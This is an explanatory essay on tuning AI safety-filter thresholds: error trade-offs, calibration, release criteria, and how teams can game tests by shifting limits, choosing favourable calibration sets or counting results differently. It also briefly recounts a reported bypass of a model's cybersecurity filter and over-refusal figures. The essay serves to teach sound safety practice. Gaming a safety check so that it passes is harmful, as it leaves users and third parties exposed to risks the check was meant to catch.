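# Tuning safety thresholds and filters under deadline pressure, and gaming them to pass tests

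## Thresholds, filters, tests and deadlines

A safety threshold is the value of a measurement at which a rule requires action. A chemical plant shuts down a reactor when the pressure reaches a set figure, a launch team holds a countdown when a reading leaves its permitted range, and an AI developer blocks a request or holds back a model when a result crosses a limit set beforehand. People choose these values and can change them, often for sound reasons. But when a product fails a check a few days before its launch, changing the threshold, the instrument or the test usually takes less time than repairing the product.

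A filter is a component that blocks, delays or diverts some inputs or outputs according to a score or a rule. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filter the company built for Claude Fable 5, an AI model it released on June 9, 2026. Small AI systems check users' requests and the model's answers. When one of them detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, the filter stops the answer and passes the request to an older, less capable model. Many chat services use something similar. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) calls the component that checks users' messages an input classifier and the one that checks the model's answers an output classifier.

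A classifier is a model that gives each item a score for belonging to a class, such as harmful requests. Many AI filters are simply a classifier with a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a filter of this kind, sets out the arithmetic. The classifier computes one raw number for the verdict "safe" and another for the verdict "unsafe", and a standard formula turns the two into a probability:

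$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The filter then compares this probability with a threshold, $\tau$, and treats the content as unsafe if the probability is high enough. A lower threshold is therefore stricter.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless case that the filter treats as dangerous. A false negative is a dangerous case that it lets through. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops:

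$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{harmless requests with a score of } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier scores 100 harmless requests and five harmful ones, and the harmful ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter catches two of the harmful requests and blocks one harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 0.6, without changing the classifier, catches three harmful requests and blocks four harmless ones. At 0.3, the filter catches all five harmful requests and blocks twelve harmless ones.

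When real detectors are set to catch more, they also raise more false alarms. In *costream* (2025), a model for detecting falls with wearable devices caught 74.8% of falls and raised 0.35 false alarms an hour at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.07, it caught 94% and raised 3.41 false alarms an hour, nearly ten times as many. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) tested a keyword filter for AI requests at three levels of strictness. Moving from the middle level to the strictest raised recall from 0.600 to 0.733 and the false-positive rate from 0.067 to 0.433. That works out to four more harmful prompts caught and eleven more harmless ones blocked. The test had only 60 prompts, so the exact rates deserve little trust, but the direction is clear enough.

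A filter can be adjusted by choosing how to count a label, not only by changing a number. The classifier in *ReasoningShield* (2025) has a middle label, "potentially harmful", which its user can count as unsafe or as safe. On one benchmark, counting it as safe instead of unsafe lowered recall from 0.880 to 0.720 and raised precision, the share of flagged items that were harmful, from 0.830 to 0.964.

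A low rate of one kind of error means little without the rate of the opposite error. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) studied guards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. For each command, the guard can execute it, ask the user or refuse. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested as a guard, asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the actions it should have run, but it ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. The paper's own guard has an adjustable threshold between executing and asking, but it refuses at every setting when refusal is the most probable verdict. Someone who loosens the threshold to spare users some questions therefore cannot accidentally disable those refusals.

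Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. In the running example, fixing the product means improving the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic filter that flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. It also resisted red teamers, people a developer engages to attack its product, better than the other systems tested.

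Developers usually set a threshold short of the point where they expect harm to begin, and this deliberate gap is called the safety margin. Anthropic set its classifiers for Fable 5 to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. With a larger margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and a user who finds a small hole in the filter tends to get a probably harmless request past it.

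A team chooses a threshold using a set of examples called the calibration set. For an earlier Anthropic filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while false positives stayed under limits fixed in advance. One limit allowed the filter to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. How strict such limits should be depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harmful requests are.

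A threshold that does well on the calibration set may do so partly by luck, so teams check the final choice on a held-out set, which they use for neither training nor tuning. *ConformalGuard* (2026) illustrates the effect of a modest error with an email filter. A false-positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human reviewers, but if the true rate in use is 1.5%, they get 750.

The results of such checks help determine whether a product or model meets its release criteria, the conditions for launch. In the running example, two simple criteria might be that the filter catches at least 95% of the harmful requests in a held-out set and blocks no more than 0.5% of ordinary requests.

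### What a team can change when a check fails

Suppose the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests a week before launch. The team can retrain the classifier, which may take longer than a week. Or it can leave the product's weakness in place and change the limit, the filter or how it is measured, or the test and its inputs. Any of these changes can turn a fail into a pass, but each may also be needed for reasons unrelated to passing.

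The limit is the quickest to change. The team can rewrite the release criterion so that 90% is enough. If the filter is failing on false positives instead, the team can raise the blocking threshold until enough harmless requests get through, but this also lets some harmful ones through.

But a threshold can also go out of date when the underlying model changes, so a team that refuses on principle to adjust it may end up with a filter that no longer works as intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then replaced the language model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, it fell by at least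 half. The classifiers' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed in any comparison. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group.

Changing the filter or the measuring method takes a little more work. A team can narrow the filter so that a troublesome subject falls outside it, or count the same results differently. In *BioFirewall* (2026), for example, AI models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins, and some of the models often refused to engage. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. If a refusal counts as a warning, the model catches most of the toxins but raises many false alarms. If the tester leaves refusals out, the measured recall changes by an order of magnitude. Because both conventions are defensible,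 a team can easily switch to the one that gives the better score.

Sometimes the old method is wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found that, in published results for a set of text filters, the software had estimated error rates by drawing a line between neighbouring points when it could have counted errors at the threshold itself. One filter had a reported false-positive rate of 0.500, but direct counting showed that it had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, a rate of 0.015. Correcting the method was right even though it made the filter look much better.

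A team can also change the test's inputs by dropping the hardest prompts, adding easy ones or choosing a format that suits the filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can affect the result. Two text-only filters received prompts as images, which they could not read, and blocked none of them, whether the prompts were harmful, harmless but written to look suspicious, or ordinary (100 of each). The filters would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the harmless images, while a test that used only the harmful ones would have made them look like poor classifiers, even though they had received no text to classify. Even with readable text, the result depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used for comparison. One filter blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than the suspicious-looking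 ones. So there is a good case for changing a test that contains only harmful prompts, or only easy harmless ones, and the new test may well make the filter look worse.

### Why deadlines push one way

The people in charge of a launch notice false positives more easily than false negatives, because anyone can spot a false positive at once, without expertise. In the week of Fable 5's launch, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and the filter moved him to a weaker model, as he recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Users complain about such errors, and a high refusal rate can by itself make a product unfit to launch. An early version of the filter that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate they call impractically high.

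False positives are also easy to count, because harmless requests are plentiful. Sharma and colleagues estimated the refusal rate of their improved filter from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Looking for false negatives in the earlier version took much more work. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and paid out $95,000. They estimated the effort at roughly 4,700 hours, with a wide margin of error. Even if such a search finds no serious hole, one may still exist.

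When a team is short of time, loosening a filter immediately improves a number that everyone can see and that is blocking the launch. The resulting harm may never occur, or it may come months later and fall on a hospital or bank that had no say in the launch date. The same pressure can affect the choice of test. François and colleagues suggest that thorough attacks on AI agents may reveal risks that require large changes to the system, and that some developers might therefore have more incentive to run simpler exercises whose findings are easier to fix.

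Fable 5 shows that a false negative can have consequences for a developer within days. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity filter, the US government learned of their report, and on June 12, three days after the launch, it placed the model under export controls. Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on July 1. The company, judging its own product, considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Government researchers who tested the safeguards also rated them as very strong. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. However, this false negative came to light because skilled outsiders went looking for one in a famous new model, and most products do not get that attention in their first week.

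A deadline can also make a filter stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The filter therefore blocked many harmless questions. This approach is available only to a developer that can tolerate many visible errors. It also mostly postpones the pressure to loosen the filter rather than removing it, since users start complaining on the first day.

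### Tuning and gaming

Tuning is changing a threshold, filter or test so that it tracks the hazard better. Gaming is changing a threshold, filter, test or test input to improve the result without reducing the hazard. In the running example, the hazard is that someone gets dangerous help from the model. The same action can be either tuning or gaming. Raising a threshold because a model update has shifted all the scores is tuning. If the scores have not shifted, raising it by the same amount because the refusal figure looks bad is gaming, since this improves only the figure and lets more harmful requests through.

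A looser filter is therefore not evidence of gaming. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained it, and the number of biology requests that the filter diverted fell by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, the change was tuning, but outsiders have only a description of what the classifier still catches, and no figure like the one for diverted requests. Fewer false positives can also improve safety because, as Chen and colleagues point out, constant interruptions train people to dismiss the warnings that matter most.

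A developer can game a test without deceiving anyone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with a strict and a loose mode, and calculates its average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. This raises the score without changing what the filter blocks, and a note under the table discloses the method. But a user has to pick a mode before the requests arrive, without knowing which one will suit them, so neither mode achieves the reported average by itself.

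People can game a test without realising it. Suppose an engineer reviews the harmful prompts that the filter missed, decides in good faith that six are mislabelled, and removes them from the test. She may be right about all six, but she checked only the misses. The prompts that the filter caught may contain just as many wrong labels, and those still count in its favour. The score rises even though the filter lets through the same prompts as before. Conversely, a manager who relaxes a limit purely to meet the launch date may remove a restriction that protected no one. Motive matters when people assign blame, but someone has to measure the hazard separately from the score that the change improved to learn whether the hazard has changed.

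## Setting a threshold before the results are known

A threshold is easiest to choose fairly before anyone knows which value would let the product pass. The team first defines the hazard and estimates how common it is. It then decides how much weight to give each kind of error, chooses a threshold on a calibration set, checks it on a held-out set, and applies a pass rule that it wrote down before the test.

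### The hazard and its base rate

A topic such as "cyber" or "violence" is too broad to define a hazard, because attackers, defenders, journalists and victims all use the same vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available filter for AI requests whose developers began with a written policy of 46 categories, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless examples that kept the topic and wording but changed the intent. The definition comes first because every label in the calibration and test sets depends on it. A team that uses a public dataset also adopts its makers' definition, and may count a flagged request as a false positive even though the team's own policy forbids it.

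The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the team is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier. These figures are invented.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
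| Harmful requests missed per day | 10 | 40 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 5.7% |

At the stricter threshold, more than 99% of blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter wrongly stops only 1% of harmless traffic. This problem would not be visible on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmful. *ConformalGuard* reports a milder case with real classifiers. When 2% of emails were malicious, a filter caught 99.6% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of legitimate emails, yet about 29% of the emails it flagged were legitimate.

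The base rate of harmful requests is hard to estimate when they are rare. A random sample of 5,000 requests from the service above would contain no harmful requests about 60% of the time. The team may therefore have to try a range of base rates and see whether its choice of threshold changes.

The base rate also affects how to read a classifier's score. Developers often train classifiers on data with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains, and the resulting probabilities are then much too high in use. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

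$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'}{1-b'} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's probability, $b$ is the base rate in its training data, $b'$ is the base rate in use, and $p'$ is the corrected probability. Suppose a classifier trained on a dataset in which half the requests are harmful gives a request a 0.99 probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in use, the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, and the corrected probability is just under 1%.

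The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did in the training data. People who reword their requests to get past a filter break that assumption.

### Pricing the two errors

Once the team has a probability that a request is harmful, it can work out whether to block the request. Let $C_{FP}$ be how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to let it through, and $C_{FN}$ how much worse it is to let a harmful request through than to block it. Both must be in the same unit, but that unit need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

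If the probability of harm is $p$, blocking is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting the request through is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

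Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, go through the same derivation and point out that standard classifiers use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 300 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/301, or about 0.33%, so the filter should block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

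The table above also gives this figure. Moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests and 30 more harmful ones, so about 0.33% of the extra blocked requests are harmful. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 300 times as bad as a false positive. Someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad, for example, should choose the looser threshold.

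Now suppose that 1,000 of the million requests are harmful instead of 100. The same move catches 300 more harmful requests, and the break-even ratio drops to about 30. Base rates and costs are interchangeable in this way, as Ling and Sheng note: doubling the base rate has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make the point more generally, showing that the problem stays the same as long as one ratio does, namely the base rate times the cost for one class divided by the same product for the other. A tenfold mistake in the base rate can therefore mislead a team as badly as a tenfold mistake in the price of harm. (The rule for $p$ does not itself change with the base rate. What changes is the probability that a given score stands for, which is why Elkan's correction has to come first.)

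One product may need several thresholds, because mistakes do more harm in some cases than in others. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. To maximize expected value, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could set a much lower threshold for requests about dangerous pathogens than for requests about petty fraud.

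The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. ConformalGuard clears the least suspicious emails automatically, sends the next group to an analyst and the next to a specialist, and blocks only the most suspicious. A needless review generally does less harm than a needless block, so review can start at a lower level of suspicion.

The rule is easy to get slightly wrong. A bank-loan example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, counts lending to a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one. A comment in the code cites Elkan and gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the costs. The rule actually gives 1/(1+5), or 1/6. The error is small here, but it would matter more if the costs were closer together. With equal costs, the ratio would be 1, and a filter with that threshold would block only items it rated as 100%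 likely to be bad.

According to the same comment, a team can use the formula directly only if its model is calibrated and its data are representative and plentiful. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are harmful.

### Fixing one error rate instead

Many teams cannot agree on how bad a miss would be, particularly when the worst outcome is many deaths and its probability is a guess. The usual alternative is to set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as possible, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. With a single score, a team can use the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or under 1%. A team that cares more about misses can instead fix recall at, say, 95% and accept however many false positives result.

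This approach is practical because it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a death. It also doesn't require knowing the base rate, since the false-positive rate depends only on harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for Anthropic's earlier filter this way.

But fixing an error rate still implies a judgment about how many false positives are as bad as one miss, even if the team never states it. A team that picks the 1% limit over the 0.1% limit in the illustration is acting as if a miss is worse than 300 false positives. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and the limit stays the same, the team is acting as if a miss is worse than 3,000, although nobody has decided that harm is now ten times worse. Working out the implied number is therefore useful even when the team chose the limit first. If nobody on the team would defend that number, the limit is probably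 wrong.

### Choosing the threshold on a calibration set

Uncalibrated scores may still be useful, because a classifier can rank requests correctly while giving the wrong probabilities. Elkan says that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank correctly. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment in such cases. Ling and Sheng describe a method of trying possible thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

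If the team has fixed a false-positive rate instead, it can score a set of harmless requests and put the threshold where 1% of them fall above it. The trouble is that the sample may happen to contain unusually easy requests, and the rate in use will then be higher than 1%. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the cut that allows for this. Call the target rate $a$ and the number of harmless calibration requests $n$. The team sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes as its threshold the score in position

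$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The filter then blocks any request that scores above the threshold.

With 2,000 harmless scores and a target of 1%, $k$ is 2,001 × 0.99, rounded up, which is 1,981. That leaves 19 calibration scores above the threshold. This works because, if nothing distinguishes a new harmless request from the other 2,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. It lands above the threshold only if it takes one of the top 20, and the chance of that is 20/2,001, or just under 1%. With fewer than 99 harmless examples, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no threshold can guarantee a 1% rate.

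The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new harmless request and the calibration requests are equally likely to have arrived in any order. It also requires the team to finish the classifier before calibrating it. ConformalGuard gives the order as training, validation, freezing the classifier, calibration on separate harmless data, and deployment. If the team later changes the model or the prompt, it has to collect new harmless examples and calibrate again.

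Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Any one set can still give a threshold that produces too many false positives, and this is more likely when the set is small. The guarantee also covers only false positives, not how many harmful requests the filter catches.

ConformalGuard compared this method with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set, using about 40,000 public emails and a target false-positive rate of 1%. One classifier was BERT, an older language model trained for the task. The other two were general chat models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers asked for the probability that an email was phishing.

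| Classifier | Different scores produced | False-positive rate: ordinary | False-positive rate: conformal | Recall: ordinary | Recall: conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept all three classifiers within the target. It made almost no difference for BERT, but it lowered GPT-4o's recall so much that the researchers would reject the model for this job at a 1% limit.

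The 4.0% figure for Claude probably exaggerates the weakness of ordinary thresholds. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold that flags 4% of such emails would have flagged about 68, when the limit allowed 17. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is more likely that many emails shared the same score and the method put the whole group on the wrong side of the threshold. The conformal rule handles ties conservatively, but a team could get much of the same benefit by counting the flagged emails at each of Claude's 11 scores. The researchers say their method only picks a better point on the existing scale and does not help a classifier tell good emails from bad ones.

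### A different calibration set gives a different threshold

The researchers also broke the exchangeability assumption on purpose. They calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron collection and tested it on those from another public collection, SpamAssassin. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. When they calibrated Claude on either collection and tested it on the other, its rate stayed below 1%. A change of source therefore does not always push the rate above the target, but a team cannot tell in advance whether it will.

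Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a larger effect in AI filters. Karne set the thresholds of seven filters so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the filters flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool of messages, taken from another public chat collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and cleaned in the same way. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS pool, the filters flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat pool. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a team that calibrated on WildChat but had users like those in LMSYS would expect 10,000 false positives a day and get at least 20,000.

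The choice of pool also changes the number of misses, even though the resulting thresholds can equally be described as "1% false positives". Karne used a set of 344 harmful requests that an AI model refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. WildGuard missed 177 of them with its WildChat threshold and 258 with its LMSYS threshold. Qwen3Guard missed 245 and 330, respectively.

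A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the team says which harmless requests it used. English made up 46% of the messages in the WildChat pool and 79% in the LMSYS pool, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contained markers where personal details had been removed. Karne dropped conversations flagged as toxic, a reasonable step when collecting harmless examples, but this may also remove harmless messages about unpleasant subjects, which a filter is most likely to stop by mistake.

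A sample of the product's own traffic is usually the best calibration set, but even that can mislead. ConformalGuard notes that an email may get a confirmed "legitimate" label because a filter cleared it automatically, an analyst looked at it or a customer vouched for it, and that each route favours a different kind of email. The paper suggests matching the mix in the calibration set to the mix in use. A team can get a misleading calibration set by accident, but one that wanted a flattering result could also choose the set to produce it.

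### Scores that cluster at 0 and 1

A threshold can only separate requests that have different scores. Suppose 3% of harmless requests score exactly 1, along with most of the harmful ones. The filter must flag all the requests that score 1 or none of them. To flag at most 1% of harmless requests, the team has to let that whole group through, including most of the harmful requests.

Filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can produce scores that leave little room for setting a threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such filter were at 0 or 1. Holding it to a 1% false-positive rate left it with only about a tenth of its recall. Once the filter has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability attached to that answer seems to carry little information about how close the case was. Na was promoting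 a competing filter that skips the reasoning, so the comparison is not neutral. That filter's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, which leaves a usable range of scores in the middle.

Karne ran into the same problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that reasons about a written policy. Its scores bunched so tightly near 1 that the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within 0.00000001 of 1. At that threshold, tiny numerical differences between runs decided some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next, so Karne had to run the filter three times and take a majority vote. When the target was 10%, the nearest available threshold gave a false-positive rate of 7.2%.

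The chat models in ConformalGuard have a related weakness because they answer in round numbers. For Claude, raising the target false-positive rate from 1% to 5% changed nothing, because the wider limit did not reach the next score on its scale. Averaging several answers can help. With GPT-4o's answers allowed to vary at random, a single run produced 33 different scores and a recall of 28.5% under conformal calibration, while the average of three runs produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. But averaging three runs triples the number of calls to the model, and the team has to decide on it before calibrating.

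It helps to look at the distribution of scores before promising a particular limit. If nearly all the scores are at the ends of the range, moving the threshold will do little, and the team needs a different classifier or a different way of getting scores from the current one.

### How nuclear engineers set a trip point

Nuclear engineers have a more settled method, which starts from the hazard and works backwards. A reactor has instruments that trigger a protective action, such as a shutdown, when a reading reaches a trip setpoint. US regulations require operators to choose the setpoint so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, endorses an industry standard for choosing setpoints, ISA-67.04.01-2018. The International Society of Automation publishes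 the standard and lists it as reaffirmed in 2025.

Engineers first work out the analytical limit, the value at which their safety analysis assumes that protection begins. They then calculate a safety margin to cover all possible sources of instrument error, and set the trip point short of the limit by that margin.

Suppose the protective action has to begin by the time the pressure reaches 110, and the instrument has three independent sources of random error, of up to 3, 2 and 1.5 units. Simply adding them gives 6.5, but independent errors seldom all reach their maximum in the same direction at the same moment. Engineers usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

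$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 1.5^2} = \sqrt{15.25} \approx 3.9$$

The highest acceptable trip point is then 110 − 3.9, so the engineers set it near 106.

The method depends on the accuracy of the three error figures, so the standard has a rule for estimating them. For each random, independent error, engineers must find a range that covers it with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level. The confidence level accounts for estimating from a limited sample. If they have too little data for that, they must use a range wide enough to bound the error and document their reasons. If an error always pushes the reading the same way, or rises and falls with another error, they cannot reduce its effect by squaring it with the others. They may add it directly instead. A constant bias of 1 unit towards low readings would lower the trip point in the example to about 105.

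Engineers can disagree about whether errors are independent, and the answer affects the margin considerably. The NRC describes a long-running discussion about drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations. A manufacturer might state a drift of up to 0.25% every six months for an instrument that runs for 24 months. If the drift keeps going in one direction, the total is 1%. If the six-month periods are independent, the square-root method gives 0.5%. An engineer who wanted a smaller margin could get one by assuming independence.

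Before these rules, according to the NRC, too little allowance for drift and changing conditions had caused operating problems. The NRC also found that many older plants had set their permitted values without any consistent analysis of instrument error. When the plants began formal reviews, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineering calculations.

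AI developers can copy the order of work more easily than the arithmetic. A pressure of 110 is a physical quantity, and a gauge's error can be measured against a better gauge. A classifier's score has no fixed relation to harm, and some of the people sending requests are trying to lower it. But Karne's two pools suggest a rough equivalent. If the same threshold can flag from 1% to 3.6% of harmless messages depending on their source, a team that can tolerate no more than 1% should calibrate to a rate well below that, even though this lowers recall.

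### The held-out check and the pass rule

Once the threshold is fixed, the team runs the filter once on held-out data and measures both errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both for its smaller model, with an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% over seven public benchmarks. At those rates, the service with a million requests a day would block about 43,000 harmless requests and miss nine or ten harmful ones. The real number of blocked harmless requests might well be lower, because such benchmarks contain many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For the same reason, the held-out set should include a sample of the product's own traffic as well as any public benchmark.

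If the filter fails, the team may be tempted to adjust the threshold and rerun the same test. After a few rounds, the held-out set becomes a second calibration set, and a pass on it may again be partly luck. The pass rule should therefore state how many attempts the team gets and where the data for another attempt comes from.

The running example's two release criteria, for recall and for false positives, need more detail to serve as a written pass rule. The rule should identify the exact classifier version, the threshold, the two sets of requests and the policy behind their labels. It should say how to count a request that the filter fails to score, because that choice mattered so much in BioFirewall. It should also say what happens after a failure and who decides.

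Nuclear plants fix a band of acceptable values on both sides of an instrument's intended setting before they test it. Technicians test each instrument regularly and record the value at which it trips before adjusting it. If that value is outside the band, staff must immediately evaluate whether the instrument is working properly before they return it to service.

Suppose the intended trip point is 106, the band runs from 105 to 107, and the instrument trips at 108. The result counts as a failure under the rule, even though 108 is below the limit of 110 and someone in a hurry could argue that the plant was protected all along. An instrument that has moved further than anyone predicted may keep moving. A trip at 103 also fails, even though it is on the cautious side. An AI team could use a two-sided rule in the same way. If a filter should flag about 1% of harmless requests and flags only 0.2%,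 the result may look excellent only because the held-out requests differ from the calibration set, as Karne's two pools differed from each other.

An engineer who is unsure how large an instrument's errors are should assume large ones when calculating the margin, so that the trip point is far enough from the limit. But the same assumption would make the test band so wide that a faulty instrument could pass. The ISA standard therefore treats larger error estimates as conservative when calculating the margin and smaller ones as conservative when setting the test band.

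ConformalGuard similarly advises rejecting a filter if meeting the false-positive target leaves it with unacceptable recall. This condition only has force if someone decides beforehand what recall is unacceptable. Suppose the team had required a recall of at least 80% with a false-positive target of 1%. GPT-4o, with a recall of 56.4%, would fail. Once the results are in, however, the team can see that a target of 5% would have raised its recall to 88.7%, with a measured false-positive rate of only 1.5%. That might be a good trade, and a team can have sound reasons to change a limit later. But the team would be choosing the new limit based on this test, so it would need fresh data to find out whether the filter meets it.

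## Changing a threshold or filter on new evidence

Even a carefully chosen threshold can turn out to be wrong. The original evidence may have been thin, the product may have changed, or someone may have since measured the hazard better. Change control is the procedure a team uses to propose, justify, approve and record a change to a safety setting. It allows the team to change a setting because of new evidence about a hazard, but not just to meet a launch date.

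### The steps of a change

Suppose an AI team's filter blocks requests that score 0.30 or more, and chemistry students complain that it blocks their coursework questions. An engineer proposes raising the threshold to 0.40.

She first states what the old limit protected against. Perhaps an earlier team chose 0.30 because one kind of harmful request tended to score about 0.35, in which case her proposal would let those requests through. If nobody remembers why the limit was set there, she should try to find out, because the reason may still apply.

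Then she presents new evidence about that hazard. The complaints are evidence of false positives, but they don't show how many harmful requests score between 0.30 and 0.40. Chemists could read a sample of requests in that range and judge how many would help someone cause harm.

The team then measures both error rates on fresh data, before and after the change. The complaints are unsuitable for this because the old filter got all of those cases wrong, so almost any loosening would look good on them. If the team only raises the threshold on the same classifier, it needs to know how much recall it would lose. A retrained classifier is harder to judge because it may catch some requests that the old one missed and miss others that the old one caught.

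It helps to run both versions on the same prompts and look at the disagreements. Suppose the old classifier misses 20 of 400 harmful prompts and the retrained one misses 30, so recall falls from 95% to 92.5%. That could be chance. But if 15 of those prompts got past both versions, then the old one alone missed 5 and the new one alone missed 15. If the two were equally good, each of these 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a result at least this bad for the new version would be

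$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{20}{i} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2%. The new classifier is probably worse at catching harmful requests, and whoever approves the change should know that.

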